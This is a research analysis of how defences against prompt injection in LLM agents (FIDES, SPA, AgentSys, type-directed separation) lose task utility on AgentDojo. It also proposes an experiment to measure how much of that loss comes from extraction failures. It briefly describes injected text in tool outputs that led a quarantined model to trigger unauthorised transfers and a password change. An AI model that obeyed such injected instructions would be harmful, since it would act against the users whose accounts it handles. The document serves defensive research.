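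These scores also depend on having a way to pick out the successful attempt. OSWorld has scripts that check the final state of the computer, but a user's desktop has none. The agent would have to ask a quarantined model whether the task looks finished, and that model reads a screen that an attacker may have altered. The agent stops too early if the model wrongly reports success, and repeats the task if the model misses a real success.

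Retrying a payment could pay an invoice twice, whereas retrying a task like changing a font is harmless. Before starting a new plan for a payment, the agent would need to check the account's recent transactions to see whether the payment has already gone through.

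## How much of the utility loss extraction failures explain

Better schemas and retries can recover only the tasks that fail because of extraction errors, and no published study counts those tasks. Several studies measure other parts of the utility loss, usually by running the same agent with one defence switched off. Their results set rough limits on the share that extraction failures explain, and these limits vary widely across models and agents.

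### Five ways to lose a task

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the supplier's invoice and the benchmark marks the task as failed. The cause could be any of these:

- A policy check blocked the payment because the account number came from an email.
- The right step depended on text hidden from the planner, such as a line saying that a newer invoice replaces this one.
- The planner made a mistake, such as naming a variable that doesn't exist.
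- An extraction call gave no usable value.
- An extraction call gave a valid but wrong value, and the agent paid the wrong amount.

An ordinary agent, which reads everything its tools return, fails some tasks too. Only the failures beyond those count as a loss.

Utility loss from an extraction failure can also be mistaken for loss caused by the policy. If the quarantined model in FIDES returns a sentence when the planner needs a date for a payment, the planner can reveal the email and read the date itself. With policy checks off, the payment then goes through and the extraction failure doesn't affect the score. With checks on, revealing the email makes the conversation untrusted, so a check blocks the payment and the policy appears to be the cause.

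FIDES and SPA both keep untrusted text from the planner by default. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) and *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) test looser designs, in which the planner reads some of the extracted values. The table shows which causes each set of results can distinguish.

| System | Policy checks | Hidden data | Planner errors | Extraction failures | Wrong values |
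|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Measured | Tasks sorted by type | Described | Not counted | Not counted |
| SPA | Measured | Tested in part | Not counted | Ceiling only | Seen only under attack |
| AgentSys | None of this kind | Not separated | Not separated | Not counted | Not counted |
| Type-directed separation | None of this kind | Blamed for one loss | Not separated | Format enforced | Not counted |

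### FIDES with two models

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo with and without policy checks, alongside an ordinary agent. They also ran a cut-down agent that hides untrusted text in variables but cannot query or reveal those variables. The tests date from May 2025, and both models are now old. Each figure below is the average utility score across the four settings, in per cent.

| Agent | GPT-4o, no checks | GPT-4o, checks | o1, no checks | o1, checks |
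|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary agent | 84.3 | 41.9 | 84.0 | 44.4 |
| FIDES | 60.6 | 50.0 | 77.6 | 60.8 |
| Cut-down agent, no queries | 46.5 | 45.9 | 18.1 | 20.2 |

With GPT-4o and no checks, FIDES scored nearly 24 points below the ordinary agent. Turning on the checks lowered its score by another 10 or 11 points. With o1, FIDES scored just over 6 points below the ordinary agent without the checks, and turning them on lowered its score by nearly 17 more. The gap without checks should include the effects of most planner errors and extraction failures. It made up about 70 per cent of the total loss with GPT-4o and less than 30 per cent with o1.

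The comparison doesn't show whether planning or reading was the weak point, because o1 took over both jobs at once. Costa and colleagues inspected the GPT-4o runs, and what they found suggests planning. The planner could query the quarantined model properly and pass the result to the next tool, but it did so inconsistently. It also confused variable names. In one Slack task, it listed all the channels although the user had already named the right one, which made the conversation untrusted for no benefit.

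The inspection gives no count for any of these causes and mentions no answers of the wrong type. Such answers may have been rare, but FIDES ran without constrained decoding and stored whatever the quarantined model returned, so an inspector could easily have overlooked one.

With the policy checks on, most of the failures were intended by Costa and colleagues. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Once the planner has read the file, the checks block the payment. These tasks fail both because of a policy check and because the next step depends on hidden data, so they can't be counted under just one cause.

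The size of each part of the loss also depends on which change is made first. With GPT-4o, adding both the checks and FIDES's hidden variables to the ordinary agent lowers utility from 84.3 to 50.0. If the checks are added first, they lower utility by 42 points, and the hidden variables then raise it by 8. If the hidden variables are added first, they lower utility by 24 points, and the checks lower it by another 11.

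#### Why the gap is not a ceiling

With o1, extraction failures may have lowered utility by more than the 6-point average gap between FIDES and the ordinary agent. The averages count the 16 banking tasks as heavily as the 40 workspace tasks. If every task counts equally, the gap shrinks to about 3 points, because FIDES beat the ordinary agent on workspace tasks by 77.5 to 70.0 per cent. Scores there varied by several points between runs, so this lead may be partly luck. But if hiding text helps with some tasks, perhaps by keeping the conversation short, the gain offsets an unknown number of losses elsewhere.

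Lucky guesses also hide losses. Under Costa and colleagues' classification, the cut-down agent should complete only the tasks that need no reading, which average 21 per cent across the settings, but with GPT-4o it scored 46.5 per cent. It picked a highly rated hotel without seeing any ratings, and found the price of a New Year's gift by choosing the only payment dated 1 January. Some tasks also count as completed if the agent does nothing.

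With o1 the same agent scored 18.1, close to what the classification predicts. According to the paper's discussion, the agent did well with o1 on tasks that require reading, but its 2 per cent score in travel, where every task requires reading, contradicts this. An agent that guesses this well can also complete a task by guessing after an extraction fails, so the GPT-4o scores probably hide some extraction failures.

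The classification gives another rough limit. With the checks on, a perfect model should complete every task whose steps don't depend on hidden text, or about 75 per cent on average. FIDES completed 60.8 per cent with o1. The 14-point gap has to include planner errors, extraction failures, wrong values and the mistakes o1 would make in any agent. The ordinary agent with o1, which had no defence, fell 16 points short of a perfect score. The two agents may have failed different tasks, but the gap for FIDES could arise without many extraction failures.

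### Blocked calls that are really planning mistakes

Kolluri and colleagues put the cost of policy checks on AgentDojo at up to 30 per cent of task completion, and argue that the usual comparison exaggerates it. A defended agent has to finish without anyone approving a blocked call. The undefended agent beside it may do anything, as though a person had approved every call in advance. Their alternative measure counts approvals:

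$$\text{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ human approvals}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

For a single agent, the difference between TCR@∞ and TCR@0 is the share of tasks in which a blocked call was the only obstacle. This difference isolates the part of the utility loss due to the policy better than comparing two different agents does, because the planner and the quarantined model stay the same.

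Even the utility loss that seems to come from the security policy is partly due to bad planning. The FIDES planner has no information about which calls the policy will refuse. Prudentia's planner has that information, and must justify revealing a variable before it does so. With no human approvals, Prudentia completed up to 9 per cent more tasks than FIDES under the same kind of policy, so a better-informed planner can complete some of the tasks that FIDES fails.

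A blocked call is also weak evidence that the check caused the failure. In most of the failed runs, Kolluri and colleagues saw the agent repeat calls that violated the policy. They let those calls proceed, but the agent still made no progress.

### SPA and the 28 per cent ceiling

SPA's results are more recent, from August 2026, but both roles used gpt-5.4-nano, a small model. Switching on the policy checks cut utility from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent. Counting each of the 97 tasks once, SPA completed 51 without the checks and 27 with them. The net loss was 10 tasks in the workspace setting, 7 in travel, 6 in Slack and 1 in banking. Tasks were usually lost because a plan passed text from an untrusted source to a tool that required trusted input.

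With the checks off, about 81 per cent of runs reached execution and 53 per cent completed the task, so about 28 per cent started and then failed. An extraction call can fail only while the plan is running, so on these figures extraction failures spoiled at most about 28 per cent of runs.

Extraction failures probably account for far less than the 28 per cent, because that figure must also cover wrong values, tool errors and wrong plans that ran as written. Girrens and Wang say that plans often ran but failed because they were incomplete or incorrect. They don't report how many runs ended in a schema violation, although SPA's interpreter stops at each one and could have logged it.

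The ceiling is uncertain by several points. The 81 per cent figure includes runs under attack, but the 53.0 per cent figure excludes them. Utility under attack was slightly higher, at 54.7 per cent, which would lower the ceiling to about 26 points. Five banking tasks also pass AgentDojo's check even if the agent does nothing. If SPA passed some of these without running a plan, more of the runs that did start a plan must have failed, which could raise the ceiling by up to 5 points.

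The number of runs that stopped early is also puzzling. SPA tests the structure of a plan before it applies the policy, so malformed plans should be about equally common whether the policy checks are on or off. With the checks off, 19 per cent of runs never reached execution, which in SPA's published algorithm can only happen if the plan is malformed. With the checks on, the policy stopped 53 per cent of runs and 37 per cent reached execution, which leaves only 10 per cent for malformed plans.

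Chance may explain some of the difference, since plans for the same task tend to resemble one another. But some of the 19 per cent may have failed during execution, and the researchers may have recorded them under another heading. In that case the upper limit on extraction failures would be about 9 points higher.

#### What the policy checks hide

With the checks on, 37 per cent of runs reached execution and about 29 per cent completed the task, so only about 8 per cent started and then failed, for any reason. Among runs that started, the success rate was about 65 per cent without the checks and 78 per cent with them. The checks reject plans that act on extracted values, which are the plans most exposed to extraction failures. Better extraction would therefore improve SPA's completion rate only slightly under its current policy. Extraction failures would matter more if a looser policy let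 more of these plans run.

The checks stopped 53 per cent of runs, but utility fell by only 24 points, so more than half of the rejected plans would probably have failed anyway. Some might have failed at an extraction call they never reached.

Girrens and Wang didn't run an ordinary agent with gpt-5.4-nano. SPA failed 46 of the 97 tasks with its policy checks off, but without that comparison there is no way to tell how many of those tasks the model would have failed with no defence. Their figures are a good measure of the utility lost to the policy checks, but not of the total loss that extraction failures are supposed to partly explain.

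#### A partial test of hidden data

In their multi-request version of AgentDojo, Girrens and Wang split each task into two to five requests and tested letting the planner read stored results from earlier requests. With policy checks off, this raised average utility only from 62.5 to 65.9 per cent. Completed banking tasks rose from 9 to 13 out of 16, but completed travel tasks fell from 14 to 10 out of 20, and the planner's output was malformed in two of the travel runs. Some banking tasks had evidently failed because the planner couldn't see the data. The test can't measure the full effect of hiding data, because the planner still saw nothing that the agent fetched during the current request.

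Splitting the tasks made more difference than revealing the data. With stored values hidden and the checks off, SPA completed 59 tasks in the split version and 51 in the original, using the same models. Shorter plans are easier to write, so planner errors may account for several of the original failures. However, the wording of the requests and the chat history also changed.

The results identify wrong extracted values only when an attack caused them. Without policy checks, 4 of the 949 attacks succeeded, all on the same banking task. The quarantined model read the injected text, and its answers led to three unauthorised transfers and a changed password. If the model misreads a value without being attacked and a payment goes wrong, the results show only a failed task.

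### AgentSys: values that the planner can read

In AgentSys, the main agent specifies what a tool should return before it sees any output. It might ask for a list of colleagues, each with a name and an email address. A short-lived worker reads the raw output and fills in those fields. The main agent then reads the worker's answer, including any free text, so an attacker's sentence in the name field can still reach it. This separation is weaker than in FIDES or SPA, but it lets the main agent base its next step on what the text contains.

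Workers can call tools of their own. If a call could change something, for example by sending a message, another model, called the validator, must approve it. The validator sees the user's request and a list of the calls so far, but no tool output.

Wen and colleagues call the returned values "schema-validated", but the software only tests whether an answer parses as a JSON object. An answer that leaves out an invoice's due date, or puts the amount in quotation marks, would pass. The main agent might handle either, since it can read the answer. If the answer doesn't parse, the software rejects it and the subtask fails. A worker that can't find the information, or can't produce a valid object, returns an error from a fixed set, and the main agent can then try something else.

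A failed parse doesn't trigger a retry. The worker gets another attempt only after the validator refuses one of its tool calls. Another model then deletes from the tool output anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker starts again with the same fields to fill. Wen and colleagues don't give a count of the error objects, which would have measured extraction failures directly.

In the main result, AgentSys scored 64.36 per cent with GPT-4o mini, slightly above the ordinary agent's 63.54 per cent. Both scores are again averages across four settings of unequal size. The published percentages correspond exactly to whole numbers of tasks, which suggests that each task was run only once.

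| Model | Ordinary agent, average | AgentSys, average | Ordinary agent, tasks of 97 | AgentSys, tasks of 97 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.54% | 64.36% | 66 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 70.86% | 76.68% | 67 | 73 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.75% | 74.87% | 82 | 72 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.31% | 84.12% | 86 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.49% | 72.68% | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.15% | 26.40% | 38 | 21 |

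With GPT-4o mini, AgentSys completed two fewer tasks than the ordinary agent, a difference that means little in a single run. The larger losses were with the two models that did best as ordinary agents and with the smallest model, Qwen. In the workspace setting, Qwen completed 18 of the 40 tasks as an ordinary agent but only 3 in AgentSys. A model that small could well fail at extraction, but it also had to plan the task and choose the fields.

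In AgentSys, GPT-5.1 lost 10 tasks while GPT-4o gained 6, so the loss doesn't always shrink as models improve, although the FIDES results might suggest that it does. One possible reason is that an ordinary agent built on a strong model already copes with long tool outputs, so it gains little from having a worker shorten them.

AgentSys also had gains and losses that nearly cancelled out. With GPT-4o mini, tasks that need up to three tool calls contributed 39.78 points to its score and 44.46 to the ordinary agent's, a loss of 4.7 points. Longer tasks contributed 24.58 and 19.08, a gain of 5.5. The net result was a gain of 0.8 points, but extraction failures could still account for part of the loss on shorter tasks.

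When Wen and colleagues kept the isolated workers but removed the validator and the clean-up step, the score fell to 56.10 per cent, about 7 points below the ordinary agent. Restoring the validator raised it to 57.66, and restoring the clean-up as well raised it to 64.36. These runs contained no attacks, so the clean-up had no injected instructions to remove. The gain may have come from the second attempt at reading the text. If so, some of the 7 points were lost to extraction failures that a retry could repair. But each task was run only once, so chance could account for much of the difference.

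The same tests include CaMeL, which scored 29.97 per cent with GPT-4o mini, less than half the ordinary agent's score. Wen and colleagues blame its rigid execution paths but don't divide the loss among causes. (These estimates don't draw on the CaMeL developers' own analysis of its failures.)

### When the allowed types are too narrow

Type-directed privilege separation lets the planner read numbers, Booleans and choices from a fixed list, but not free text. Jacob and colleagues enforced this format with the model providers' structured-output features. They built one agent for each of three jobs and compared each with an ordinary agent.

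| Job | Model | Ordinary agent | Type-directed agent |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Scheduling a meeting by email | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The scheduling result is easy to explain because the planner needs the other person's free times, and a list of one-hour slots conveys them completely.

The shopping result is weaker evidence about extraction failures than it seems, because the test hardly depends on the extracted values. The quarantined model turned each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for its relevance. But the benchmark scores a purchase by whether the product matches the features and price in the user's request. Jacob and colleagues had a model write the reviews and added them to the product pages themselves. An agent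 that ignored the reviews might have scored just as well.

The bug-fixing agent had a harder task. Its quarantined model read the bug report, explored the code and returned a typed answer containing a bug category from a list of about 50, an estimate of the fix's complexity, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. Another agent, which hadn't seen the report, used this answer to write three repair plans. A model that had read the report chose the best plan and returned only its number. The repair agent worked from the chosen plan and the typed answer.

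Suppose a bug report describes a function that raises an error when it should return an empty list. The quarantined model can correctly return "uncaught exception" and the right line numbers, but the schema has no field for "return an empty list". The repair may fail even though every field is valid and correct.

The type-directed agent fixed 81 of the 180 bugs and the ordinary agent fixed 123. Jacob and colleagues attribute the difference to missing natural-language context. That explanation is consistent with the design, but they didn't test it, for example by showing the repairing agent the full report and changing nothing else. The quarantined model may also have returned valid values that pointed to the wrong code in some cases. Comparing its line numbers with the official fixes would show how often this happened.

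Whatever the mix, the loss occurred with format enforcement already in place, and a retry would have to fit the same schema. It also occurred with GPT-5.2, the strongest model in any of the four sets of results, so using a good model doesn't eliminate this kind of loss.

Jacob and colleagues report that they developed the schema through considerable testing on a separate set of bugs. A planner that writes a schema during a request cannot test it first, so narrow schemas are probably more common in SPA than in these hand-built agents.

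### An experiment that would isolate the share

The existing comparisons change too much at once. A better test would save a set of plans and rerun them while changing only the extracted values. SPA suits this test well because its plans don't change during a run. The table lists the five runs needed, with invented scores.

| Run | What happens to the extracted values | Policy checks | Invented score |
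|---|---|---|---:|
| A | An ordinary agent reads all the text itself | Off | 80% |
| B | The researchers replace every value with a correct one | Off | 70% |
| C | They replace only the unusable values and leave wrong ones alone | Off | 66% |
| D | The plan uses whatever the quarantined model returns | Off | 63% |
| E | As in D | On | 40% |

The total loss is then a sum of four differences:

$$A-E=(A-B)+(B-C)+(C-D)+(D-E)$$

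A minus B is the utility lost by planning without the text, through either planner errors or hidden data. B minus C is the loss from wrong values, C minus D the loss from extraction failures, and D minus E the loss from the policy checks. Runs B to E use identical plans, so planning can't cause the last three differences. With the invented scores, extraction failures account for 3 of the 40 points lost, or 7.5 per cent.

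The correct values could come from AgentDojo's simulated accounts, whose contents are fixed. The researchers would have to write a value for every call in the plan, including calls after the point where SPA would normally stop, because a later extraction may also fail once the first failure is corrected. Every run would also need a fresh copy of the accounts so that a payment made in one run doesn't appear in the next.

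Some calls have no correct answer that fits the schema, for example when it requires a due date and the invoice gives none. The researchers should count these cases separately as schema mistakes by the planner, then rerun them with a nullable field. A free-text summary can be correct in many different ways, so it would be enough to check that the replacement contains the facts the task needs.

Separating the effects of constrained decoding and retries takes four versions of run D: one with neither, one with constrained decoding only, one with retries only, and one with both. The retries should stay inside the quarantine. The version with neither shows how much utility there is to recover, and the other three show how much each remedy recovers alone and whether adding the second still helps. Each version also needs a count of wrong values, because either remedy can lead the model to invent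 values.

Fixed plans won't work for FIDES, because its planner reacts to results as they arrive. The researchers could instead have changed one model at a time, pairing the weaker GPT-4o as the planner with o1 as the reader and then swapping them. This would have shown whether planning or reading produced most of o1's improvement.

A single pass through AgentDojo gives only 97 runs, which is too few. If extraction failures change the outcome in 3 per cent of runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be roughly 0 to 6 per cent. Ten saved plans per task, or 970 runs, would narrow it to about 2 to 4 per cent if the runs were independent. The interval would be somewhat wider if plans for the same task share the same faults. The test should also include tasks with many more extraction calls than AgentDojo's, because failures accumulate over a long plan.
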